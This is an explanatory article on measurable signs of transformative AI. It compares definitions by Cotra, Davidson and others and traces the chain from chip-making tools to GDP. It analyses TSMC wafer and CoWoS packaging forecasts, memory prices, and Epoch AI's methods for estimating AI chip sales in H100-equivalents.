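# Chip output, compute spending and other measurable signs of transformative AI

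## What counts as a sign of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists, central-bank staff and forecasters who take the possibility seriously look for measurable signs of it. AI provides many such signs because it runs on physical equipment. A small number of factories make the chips, a few very large companies buy most of them, and those purchases appear in company accounts, customs records and government statistics well before national income changes.

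Whether a number is a sign of transformative AI depends on how the term is defined. The definitions in use differ more than their shared comparison with the Industrial Revolution suggests.

### Definitions in use

Ajeya Cotra, who published a widely discussed forecast in 2020 while at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, expressed the comparison as a growth rate. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact as the industrial or agricultural revolution, and made this precise as economic growth ten times faster than today's. She explained the factor of ten in the Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), saying that growth rose from roughly 0.1 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution to roughly 1 per cent after it. Growth is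 now 2 to 3 per cent a year, so a tenfold acceleration would mean 20 to 30 per cent, and the economy would double about every two and a half years instead of every 25.

Such a jump would be obvious in the statistics, but Cotra dates transformative AI from when systems exist that would cause it if their developers sold them wherever they were profitable. If developers held the systems back or used them for military advantage, growth would stay ordinary. So under her definition, 20 per cent growth would be strong evidence of transformative AI, but 3 per cent growth would not rule it out. An observer would also need to know what the systems can do and how much hardware exists to run them. By 2022 Cotra had come to think that systems good mainly at programming might be enough to start the process by speeding up AI research. If she is right, the earliest sign would appear inside AI companies.

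Economists have proposed a lower threshold. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, uses growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that growth in labour and capital does not explain. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the paper's threshold is at least 3 to 5 times the historical rate. In a country where productivity had been growing by 1 per cent a year, it would have to grow by at least 3 to 5 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary, but still far below Cotra's figure.

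The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* defines its subject as a technology-driven transformation "at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution" that happens much faster. Its main example is an economy in which a shortage of workers no longer limits output, because machines increasingly make and improve other machines. The lab looks for a pattern across several series instead of setting a single threshold. Growth should rise sharply. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital and not to workers, should also rise, and computers and software should make up more of the capital. Interest rates should rise because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save unless the return is high, and because each extra machine earns more. As of July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of this pattern.

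Another approach defines the threshold by capability rather than growth. Tom Davidson, in a report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, partly because GDP may respond late or weakly to what AI can do. "Readily" means that automation would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year if it prioritised them. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for human labour, so Davidson calculates that AI that took over 20 per cent of that work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. However, no statistical office publishes the share of tasks automated, and Davidson concedes that it is hard to measure. He relied instead on estimates of the AI market, which ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion when he wrote and implied that AI could readily automate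 less than 1 per cent of cognitive tasks.

### From chip-making tools to incomes

Every definition above concerns the end of a long chain that starts with chip-making tools, the machines that print and etch circuits onto silicon. One can count the machines shipped or the money chipmakers spend on them. Factories use the tools to process wafers, the silicon discs from which they cut processor dies, and state their capacity in wafers a month.

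A bare die cannot run a large model, so manufacturers use advanced packaging to join processor dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory into one unit. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, calls its version for AI chips CoWoS. Packaging capacity is also measured in wafers a month. Memory is harder to track by volume, so *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, uses Korean export prices as a proxy for its cost. The Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply about 70 per cent of the world's DRAM, the standard type of working memory, and most of its high-bandwidth memory. By May 2026 memory made up nearly two-thirds of an AI chip's component costs, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI and produces much of the public data on chips.

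Finished AI chips can also be counted, but a plain count misleads because the chips differ so much in power. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* therefore converts them into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them make 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65 per cent more than in the second. The computing capacity of those shipments doubled over the same period, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

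Buyers install the chips in data centres, whose capacity is usually measured in electric power. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, then by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other overheads. A million H100s at 700 watts each would need about 1.75 gigawatts. Researchers can also count sites one by one, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered only 86 sites in September 2026, with an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute. Spending on data centres appears in figures for construction and for capital expenditure, which is what a firm spends on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers.

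Data centres use their AI chips mainly for training, which makes a model, and inference, which runs it to produce answers. One can count the operations in a training run, or the tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) processed during inference. Developers publish little about how they divide their chips between these uses, so Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for five of the largest developers.

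Hardware is only part of what makes a trained model capable, and Davidson's report has a simple identity for the whole:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute is the product of spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. If a developer triples its spending, buys chips that do 1.4 times as much per dollar and halves the compute needed to reach a given level of performance, its effective compute rises 8.4 times (3 × 1.4 × 2). Someone who tracked only the chips would see a rise of 4.2 times, because factory and customs records don't capture algorithmic efficiency.

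Sales of AI services, which can be measured as revenue, come after inference. The last stage is output and incomes: GDP, productivity, wages, interest rates and the capital share.

In Soto and colleagues' three-stage version of this chain, capabilities improve and costs fall, then firms invest and adopt, and finally productivity and the labour market change. They take this order from research on general-purpose technologies, which are technologies, such as electricity, that are used in most industries. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of economic analysis, puts much the same measures in a different order. It starts with investment, which leads to better and cheaper models, followed by usage and revenue. Both orders are defensible because the chain is partly a loop, in which revenue, or the expectation of it, pays for the next round of chips. Both accounts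 place changes in economy-wide productivity late in the chain.

### Leads, stocks and prices

A leading indicator moves before the change it signals, and a lagging indicator moves after it. Data-centre construction is a leading indicator because companies build data centres before filling them with computers. Total factor productivity is a lagging indicator. According to the White House chapter, many of the American productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that firms had bought in the 1970s and 1980s.

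A flow is an amount per period, such as the chips sold in one quarter. A stock is the amount in existence at a given moment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, for example, put cumulative world capacity at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in its first release, in early 2026. If chip sales levelled off, the stock would keep growing for as long as new chips outnumbered retired ones. In January 2026 Epoch AI said that total available computing capacity, a stock, had grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, but it had fitted that trend to quarterly sales, a flow. Its October figure of about 2.5 times a year also describes quarterly sales, this time since 2024. The later figure is lower largely because it leaves out 2023, when Epoch AI finds that sales were growing roughly sixfold a year, so the two figures are not evidence of a sudden slowdown during 2026.

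When prices change, spending on computing hardware doesn't track the quantity of computing bought. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in the last quarter of 2025 bought about 2.3 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on the older H100 or H200. The quantity of computing can therefore grow quickly while spending stays flat. Conversely, when memory becomes scarce and expensive, spending rises without any increase in computing. Statisticians correct for price changes with a deflator, a price index used to convert spending into an estimate of quantity, but any errors in the index carry over to the estimate.

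Sources give growth as either a doubling time or a yearly multiple. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. A doubling time of nine months therefore means growth of 2^1.33, or about 2.5 times a year, and seven months means 2^1.71, or about 3.3 times. The doubling time in months is 12 times the logarithm of 2, divided by the logarithm of the yearly factor. In each row of the table, one figure comes from the source and the other is calculated from it.

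| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models, since 2020 | about 5 months | 5× | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of the largest AI data centre, since August 2024 | 7 months | 3.3× | Epoch AI |
| Computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 9 months | 2.5× | Epoch AI |
| Power capacity of the largest AI data centre, since mid-2024 | 10 months | 2.3× | Epoch AI |
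| The economy after a tenfold acceleration | 2.5 years | 1.3× | AXRP |
| The economy at its recent pace | 25 years | 1.03× | AXRP |

Small differences in doubling time compound quickly. Over three years, a quantity that doubles every nine months grows 16-fold, and one that doubles every seven months grows about 35-fold. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is possible because chip and compute figures started from a very small base, so they can grow several-fold a year while the economy around them grows by 3 per cent.

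### Three tests for an indicator

An indicator is more useful if it appears early. Orders for chip-making tools and packaging capacity do, because chipmakers must commit to them before they can make more chips. Productivity and the capital share change later, so a government that waited for them might learn of the transformation only after it was well under way.

An observation helps distinguish transformative AI from a mere investment boom only to the extent that it is more likely under one than the other. If companies built data centres in expectation of enormous profits that never came, chip sales, construction and capital expenditure would all rise just as they would on the way to a real transformation. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose record chip sales have a 90 per cent chance of occurring in either case, while a sustained jump in productivity has a 60 per cent chance under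 transformation and a 15 per cent chance under a boom. Seeing record chip sales should then leave the odds of transformation unchanged, while seeing the jump in productivity should multiply them by four.

Soto and colleagues name three observations of this more useful kind: a lasting change in the job market for the groups most exposed to AI, productivity gains that accompany capital expenditure, and productivity growth in heavily exposed industries that increasingly exceeds growth elsewhere. All three come late in the chain, so an indicator that does well on this test is usually not an early sign. Some indicators fail the test because theory does not settle which way they should move. The Stanford lab left the ratio of capital to output out of its tracker for this reason. The ratio might rise at first, as machines accumulate before they raise output much, and fall later, if each machine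 produces far more than before.

Indicators differ in how far their reported figures can be trusted. Audited accounts give reliable totals but are often vague about what the money bought. Amazon consistently spends the most of the large technology companies, but Soto and colleagues point out that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its gross property and equipment at the end of 2025; much of the rest serves its warehouses and deliveries. Chip counts measure exactly the right thing, but they are mostly estimates. In its chip database, Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90 per cent range from 580,000 to 797,000. For the Chinese company Huawei, Epoch AI has no comparable revenue model to work from and warns users not to take its ranges too literally.

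## Factory capacity for AI chips

Manufacturers need three scarce inputs to make an AI chip: leading-edge wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Factories make the processor dies on leading-edge wafers, which they process with the newest generations of chip technology. The industry names these generations in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer ones, and in 2026 the newest in mass production were 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre. The high-bandwidth memory comes from other companies' factories, and advanced packaging joins it to the dies.

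### Output depends on the scarcest input

Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large processor dies with eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase as Nvidia Blackwell and Rubin*. The number of such chips that manufacturers can finish in a month is therefore the smallest of these quantities:

- processor dies ÷ 2
- packaging wafers × packages per wafer
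- memory stacks ÷ 8

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each chip needs two dies, one package and eight memory stacks, and that a month's supply is 2.4 million working dies, 100,000 packaging wafers that hold 15 packages each, and 8 million memory stacks. The dies are enough for 1.2 million chips, the packaging for 1.5 million and the memory for 1 million, so output is 1 million chips. An estimate based on packaging alone would be 50 per cent too high. More packaging capacity would not increase output, but 20 per cent more memory would raise it to 1.2 million, at which point the supply of dies would become the limit.

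The reported bottleneck in AI chip production changed during 2026. In January, TSMC's management said that its own wafer supply was the main bottleneck for AI, according to the summary in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July, its chairman and chief executive, C.C. Wei, described packaging capacity as "extremely tight", according to Wang (2026) in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*. By September, 3-nanometre wafers, 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift*.

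For 2027, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of the special glass cloth and substrates that sit under the finished package. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported the forecast in *2027年高階AI加速器突破2500萬顆 ASIC出貨首超GPU*, along with an industry rumour that Nvidia may sell some versions of its Rubin Ultra chip with less memory. If so, a memory shortage would reduce both the number of chips and the memory in each one. Testing can also slow output. Tom's Hardware reports that Blackwell takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and that its successor Rubin could take up to seven times as long.

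### Sales, budgets and building sites

On 15 October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 sales growth in dollars from slightly more than 40 per cent to 44 per cent, but kept its capital budget for the year at $60–64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Sales in 2026 come almost entirely from factories that TSMC had already built and equipped, while the capital budget pays largely for buildings and machines that will produce chips later.

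TSMC's budget had grown since April, when it was $52–56 billion, according to a US bank's note described in 聯合新聞網's *外資大幅上修台積電 SoIC 產能 重申正向*. TSMC had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, including $13.84 billion in the third quarter, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. To reach the bottom of its raised range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, 40 per cent more than in the third. If it fell short, late deliveries of machines would be as likely a cause as weaker demand.

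Building sites indicate capacity still further ahead, but reports of the October call give different counts of them. 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, quotes Wei as saying that TSMC had nearly 25 construction projects around the world, but the transcript in the same article gives nearly 20 factories. In the transcript, Wei also says TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, a total of 18 or 19, so the lower figure looks right unless the higher one includes projects other than factories. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026) also gives about 20.

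According to 张, TSMC expects one new 3-nanometre factory in Tainan to start mass production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. Its second Arizona factory should start in the third quarter of 2027, and its second Japanese one in 2028. None of these factories can add to sales in 2026.

Part of the growth in sales also comes from higher prices. A Taiwanese broker expects TSMC's average wafer price to rise by 3 to 4 per cent in 2026 and by at least 10 per cent in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*. If sales grew by 30 per cent in a year when prices rose by 10 per cent, the quantity sold would have grown by only 18 per cent (1.30 ÷ 1.10). TSMC's accounts don't report AI sales separately. Its high-performance computing segment brought in 68 per cent of revenue in the third quarter, but Market Business News notes that the segment covers more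 than AI.

TSMC says it is too early to give a budget beyond 2026, though it expects to spend significantly more in 2026–2028 than in the previous three years. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecasts spending of $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, compared with an average forecast of about $75 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積電明年資本支出上看900億美元！估3奈米產能利用率衝破120%* (2026). Both banks raised their forecasts partly because equipment had become more expensive, so not all of the extra spending will add capacity.

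JPMorgan also forecasts that TSMC will spend $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. It expects TSMC to add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times as much as in an average year. The yearly addition would therefore grow by 50 per cent between 2027 and 2028, while spending would grow by only 21 per cent. That 50 per cent is much closer to the growth in spending a year earlier, since $90 billion in 2027 would be about 45 per cent more than the midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget range. Two years of forecasts can't establish a rule, but this is what one would expect if each year's budget mainly determined how much capacity TSMC added the next year.

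### How much of the leading edge goes to AI

AI chips share TSMC's newest production lines with phone and computer processors. According to 聯合新聞網's report on the 2027 capital forecasts, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis expected AI to take nearly 60 per cent of 3-nanometre output in the second half of 2026 and to push the lines above 100 per cent of capacity. The broker KGI expects utilisation of more than 120 per cent in 2027. A factory can exceed its rated capacity for a time by getting more wafers through the same machines, but a forecast as high as 120 per cent may partly reflect orders that TSMC can't fill.

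DIGITIMES expects 3-nanometre production lines to make 75.4 per cent of the high-end AI chips shipped worldwide in 2027. It expects another 6.6 per cent to come from TSMC's 2-nanometre lines and 14.1 per cent from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC.

AI's share of a production line also limits how fast AI chip output can grow. When that share is small, TSMC can make many more AI chips by making fewer phone chips. Once it reaches 60 per cent, giving AI the whole line would raise AI chip output by only two-thirds. Further growth has to come from new lines or from more computing power per wafer. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, which adds some capacity before the new factories open.

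### Estimates of packaging capacity

Analysts publish estimates of how many wafers a month TSMC's CoWoS packaging lines can process. TSMC's capital budget doesn't show this capacity, only planned spending. A Taiwanese broker put packaging at about 20 per cent of the 2026 budget, up from about 10 per cent before, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI 加速器需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預期*. That would be roughly $12–13 billion.

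TechNews' *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (2026) reports that the Japanese bank Mizuho raised its estimate for 2026 from 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month because of demand for server processors. Equipment makers' figures, reported in 东方财富网's *消息称台积电CoWoS 2027年月产能目标至少20万片* (2026), rise from a little over 30,000 in 2024 to 70,000 in 2025 and more than 130,000 at the end of 2026, up from TSMC's original plan of 110,000 for that date. Tom's Hardware gives industry estimates cited by the research firm TrendForce. UBS's forecast comes from 聯合新聞網's *ASIC、CPU推動CoWoS產能擴張 瑞銀按讚11台廠* (2026), and DIGITIMES's from 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%*.

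| Forecaster | Wafers a month, 2026 | Wafers a month, 2027 | Companies counted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mizuho | 140,000 | – | TSMC | TechNews |
| Equipment makers | over 130,000 at year-end | about 200,000; optimists 240,000–260,000 at year-end | TSMC | 东方财富网 |
| Estimates cited by TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 | TSMC | Tom's Hardware |
| DIGITIMES | – | 220,000 at year-end | TSMC | 聯合新聞網 |
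| UBS | 160,000 at year-end | 270,000 at year-end | All suppliers | 聯合新聞網 |

These are all outside estimates. The equipment makers' series is the closest to TSMC, because they based it on what TSMC had told them and they need to know how many machines to build. TSMC's executives have been vaguer in public. In October Wei said it would be hard for CoWoS capacity to meet demand even with large expansions every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026).

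The forecasts differ partly because they count different companies. UBS's total for the end of 2027 includes 70,000 wafers a month at ASE and 20,000 at Amkor, two packaging companies that offer similar processes to TSMC's. UBS's total is the highest, but its figure for TSMC alone, 180,000 wafers a month, is the lowest of the 2027 forecasts.

The 106,000 that TrendForce cited and Mizuho's 140,000 could both be right if the first is an average for 2026 and the second a year-end figure. If TSMC's capacity rose steadily from 70,000 at the end of 2025 to 140,000 at the end of 2026, it would average 105,000 over the year.

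Other differences are real disagreements about the same company's capacity. For the end of 2027, UBS and DIGITIMES differ by 40,000 wafers a month on TSMC, while for ASE, DIGITIMES expects 45,000 a month and UBS 70,000. Anyone tracking capacity over time should use one forecaster's series, because switching from UBS's world total to another firm's TSMC figure would make capacity appear to fall when it hadn't.

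### From packaging wafers to chips

A DIGITIMES forecast can be used to convert packaging wafers into chips. In *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026), DIGITIMES expects suppliers worldwide to ship 26 million high-end AI chips in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8 per cent of them. In the same forecast, demand for CoWoS is 2.165 million wafers for the year, according to 聯合新聞網's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*.

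26 million × 0.858 = 22.3 million chips

22.3 million chips ÷ 2.165 million wafers = 10.3 chips per wafer

The result is a minimum, because some of the wafers carry other products. Two server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, will use some CoWoS capacity in 2027. If such products took a fifth of the wafers, each remaining wafer would have to yield 12.9 AI chips. Their share may be smaller than that. TSMC's packaging lines are full and it gives AI chips priority, which pushes orders for server processors to ASE and Amkor, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026).

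The forecast of 2.165 million wafers, or about 180,000 a month, is for customer demand, which may exceed what TSMC can process. If TSMC's monthly capacity rose steadily from 140,000 wafers at the start of 2027 to the 220,000 that DIGITIMES expects at the end, it would also average 180,000, so TSMC seems able to meet the demand. But any delay in the expansion would leave it with too little capacity.

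The number of AI chips per wafer varies widely between customers. DIGITIMES expects Google to ship about 8 million TPUs in 2027, and expects Broadcom and MediaTek, which supply them, to need a combined 393,000 CoWoS wafers. That implies at least 20 TPUs per wafer, about twice the average for all AI chips. A shift in orders from Nvidia to Google could therefore raise the number of AI chips produced without any new packaging capacity.

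Larger packages have the opposite effect. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a lithography machine can expose in one shot. TSMC already mass-produces 5.5-reticle packages, is developing nine-reticle ones, and plans a 14-reticle version with up to 20 memory stacks for 2028, according to 周 (2026), in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*. A wafer holds only four nine-reticle packages, according to the US bank's April note. The table applies that figure to the 2027 wafers, on the simplifying assumption that all of them carry AI chips.

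| Use of 2.165 million packaging wafers | AI chips per wafer | AI chips a year |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES's expected mix for 2027 | 10.3 | 22.3 million |
| Half the wafers carry nine-reticle packages | 7.2 | 15.5 million |
| All the wafers carry nine-reticle packages | 4 | 8.7 million |

To package 22.3 million chips at four per wafer, TSMC would need about 465,000 wafers a month, more than twice what DIGITIMES expects it to have at the end of 2027. Larger packages hold more processor dies and memory, so computing capacity would fall by less than the chip count. It could still fall, because large rectangles waste more of a round wafer's edge. Four packages of nine reticles use only 36 reticles of a wafer's area, compared with 55 for ten packages of 5.5 reticles, if that many fit. TSMC is developing CoPoS, which uses rectangular panels instead of round wafers, partly to keep down the cost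 of large packages.

### Memory supply and Korean prices

Memory has become the largest part of the chip business by value. DIGITIMES expects memory sales to more than triple in 2026 to $961 billion, or 57 per cent of all chip sales. It expects the revenue of contract chipmakers such as TSMC to grow by 34.5 per cent that year, to $262 billion. Memory makers can't triple their output in a year, so most of the increase in memory sales must come from higher prices.

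Samsung's profit forecast also suggests that memory prices have risen. The company expected its third-quarter operating profit to be more than 780 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). Selling more memory at the old price would not have increased profit nearly ninefold.

Soto and colleagues take Korean export prices from two Bank of Korea indices, one for DRAM and one for semiconductors in general. Neither isolates high-bandwidth memory. Demand for it still affects the DRAM index indirectly, because high-bandwidth memory is made of stacked DRAM dies, and a manufacturer that makes more of it has fewer wafers left for ordinary DRAM. A shortage of AI memory can therefore raise the price of memory for phones and laptops. But a recovery in phone sales would also raise the index, so an increase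 alone doesn't show that AI is the cause.

The index is more useful alongside a measure of quantity, such as the number of memory chips that Korea exports. If prices rise while quantities barely change, buyers are competing for a fixed supply, which limits how much computing they can install. If prices fall while quantities rise quickly, new factories are relieving the shortage. If both fall, demand has weakened. Soto and colleagues regard the combination of falling prices and rising quantities as important for AI's wider effects, because cheaper chips and memory would help AI compete with human labour on cost.

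### The US production index

The Federal Reserve publishes a monthly index of how much American factories produce, with a separate series for semiconductors and other electronic components. Soto and colleagues suggest comparing that series with capital expenditure. If both rise, supply is expanding to meet demand. If spending rises but production doesn't, supply may be constrained, or buyers may be paying more for the same quantity.

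However, the index is a poor measure of AI chip manufacturing. It counts only production in the United States, while TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. It also covers chips for cars and household appliances, as well as parts such as circuit boards and connectors. When TSMC's second Arizona factory starts production in 2027, the index should rise even if the company cuts its wafer production in Taiwan by the same amount. The two new factories in Tainan won't affect it. The index is a better measure of whether chip production is moving to the United States.

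### More than an ordinary chip cycle

The chip industry has a long history of booms that ended in slumps. During a shortage, customers order more than they need in the hope of getting enough, and manufacturers respond by building factories. The factories open at about the same time, customers cancel their surplus orders, and prices fall. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, world chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, by about 12 per cent in 2019 and by about 8 per cent in 2023. Memory sales usually fall most, and in 2019 they fell by about a third.

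The present expansion is unusually large. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC has about 20 factory buildings under construction, compared with four or five at a time in the past. An expansion of this size would also leave more factories idle if demand failed. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that chipmakers would be affected quickly if the biggest buyers slowed their spending.

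TSMC has tried to guard against inflated orders. Wei said in October that the company had sent its own staff to check construction progress and power supply at American data centres, and that the results were good. Those checks make it less likely that customers are ordering chips they can't install, but don't show whether the data centres will earn enough to justify the next round of orders.

The chip industry as a whole shrank in 2023, yet total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's estimate. AI demand seems to have stopped following the industry's usual cycle, though it was then too small to affect the total much. Something similar may be happening on a larger scale in 2026. TSMC reported in October that higher component prices and an uncertain economy were hurting consumer markets, yet it still raised its sales forecast.

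The harder test will come in 2028, when most of the new 3-nanometre factories should be running and TSMC's packaging capacity should be about three times its 2025 level. In an ordinary cycle, production lines would then start to empty, memory prices and shipments would fall together, and TSMC would cut its capital budget. Growth would look more lasting if the lines stayed full despite the new capacity, memory shipments kept growing as prices fell, and TSMC raised its budget again. The evidence would be stronger still if phone and computer sales were weak, since AI would then have to account for the growth.

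## AI chips sold and computing capacity installed

Factory capacity limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Most chip designers don't publish how many they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. It uses a different method for each because they disclose different information.

### Nvidia's revenue divided by its prices

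For Nvidia, the largest seller, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips ÷ average price per chip

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter and separates computing products from networking equipment. Computing products brought in $102.3 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI treats 95 to 99 per cent of this revenue as hardware sales and the rest as software and cloud services. It then splits the hardware revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price.

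The price per chip is uncertain because large customers negotiate discounts and Nvidia sells some chips singly and others inside servers, whose other components also count as computing revenue. Epoch AI uses a 2025 price range of $22,000 to $30,000 for the H100 and H200, the main chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. It estimates that these chips had brought in about $126 billion by October of that year, which would be 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000.

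In late 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 6 million of the newer Blackwell generation outside China. He counted the two dies in each Blackwell package separately, so the usual count would be 3 million Blackwells. Epoch AI's model, which can be checked against these figures, gave 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwells. A Blackwell performs about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100, a Hopper chip, so using Huang's figures would raise the model's estimate of Nvidia's total computing capacity outside China by about 8 per cent.

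### Supplier revenue for Google's TPUs

Google designs its TPUs and buys them from Broadcom, which arranges their manufacture, so Epoch AI starts its TPU estimate from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom earned almost exactly $20 billion from AI chips and networking products in its 2025 financial year. Custom AI processors made up about 65 per cent of that, or $13 billion. Google probably accounted for about 90 per cent of this, or roughly $12 billion, through TPUs.

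Neither company publishes the price of a TPU. Epoch AI adds up the estimated cost of the processor die, memory, packaging and other parts, then allows for Broadcom's gross margin, which is the share of the price left after production costs:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

A TPUv7 with a production cost of $5,000 would cost Google $12,500 at a 60 per cent margin and $10,000 at a 50 per cent margin. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 25 per cent more chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the price is $12,000, and the outside estimates it cites range from $8,000 to $13,000.

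Epoch AI also has to work out which TPU models Google bought. A billion dollars would buy 244,000 of the cheaper TPUv6e at $4,100 each, or 83,000 TPUv7s at $12,000. A mistake about the mix could therefore change the estimated number of chips almost threefold. It would change the estimated computing capacity much less, since the older chips would be equivalent to about 226,000 H100s and the newer ones to about 194,000.

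Epoch AI uses a similar method for AMD as for Nvidia, but AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors together. AMD has said that its AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For most quarters, Epoch AI has to estimate the chips' share of data-centre revenue, which it puts at 25 to 40 per cent for the second quarter of 2025.

### Amazon and the Chinese designers

Amazon installs its Trainium chips in its own data centres and rents them out, so the number of chips can't be estimated by dividing sales revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), an early account of Epoch AI's methods, starts with two campuses in Indiana and Mississippi that Amazon built for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It uses satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that the two sites had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January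 2026. It assumes these were about half of all the Trainium2 chips in use and estimates a total of 2.5 million, with a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

In February 2026 Amazon said that it had 1.4 million chips. The estimate by You and colleagues was 1.8 times that number, and even the bottom of their range was well above it. Epoch AI now thinks the two sites had about 1.03 million chips at the end of 2025, or 74 per cent of Amazon's total. The estimate was therefore about a quarter too high for the sites, but the larger mistake was to assume that they held only half of the total. Satellite images can help researchers count the chips at a site only if they have located it.

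For Huawei, Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates, which for 2025 range from 200,000 Ascend chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). The Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China. The investment research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000, split equally between the 910B and the more powerful 910C, while SemiAnalysis estimated that four-fifths were 910Cs. SemiAnalysis's total is 15 per cent larger than Bernstein's in chips but about 40 per cent larger in computing capacity. Epoch AI relies mainly on SemiAnalysis and estimates 530,000 H100-equivalents for the year.

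Cambricon sold 117,436 chips in 2025, according to its annual report. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips meant for use outside data centres, which leaves about 110,000 of the company's main AI chip. Each has about a quarter of an H100's computing capacity, so together they have the capacity of about 29,000 H100s.

### Converting chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips of each model, then converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak 8-bit speeds with the H100's. A million TPUv7s, for example, count as 2.3 million H100s. The conversion matters most for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. Each H20 counts as only 0.15 of an H100. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had sold about 362,000 H20s and 521,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, in the first quarter of 2025. The H20s added 54,000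 H100-equivalents and the B200s added 1.3 million.

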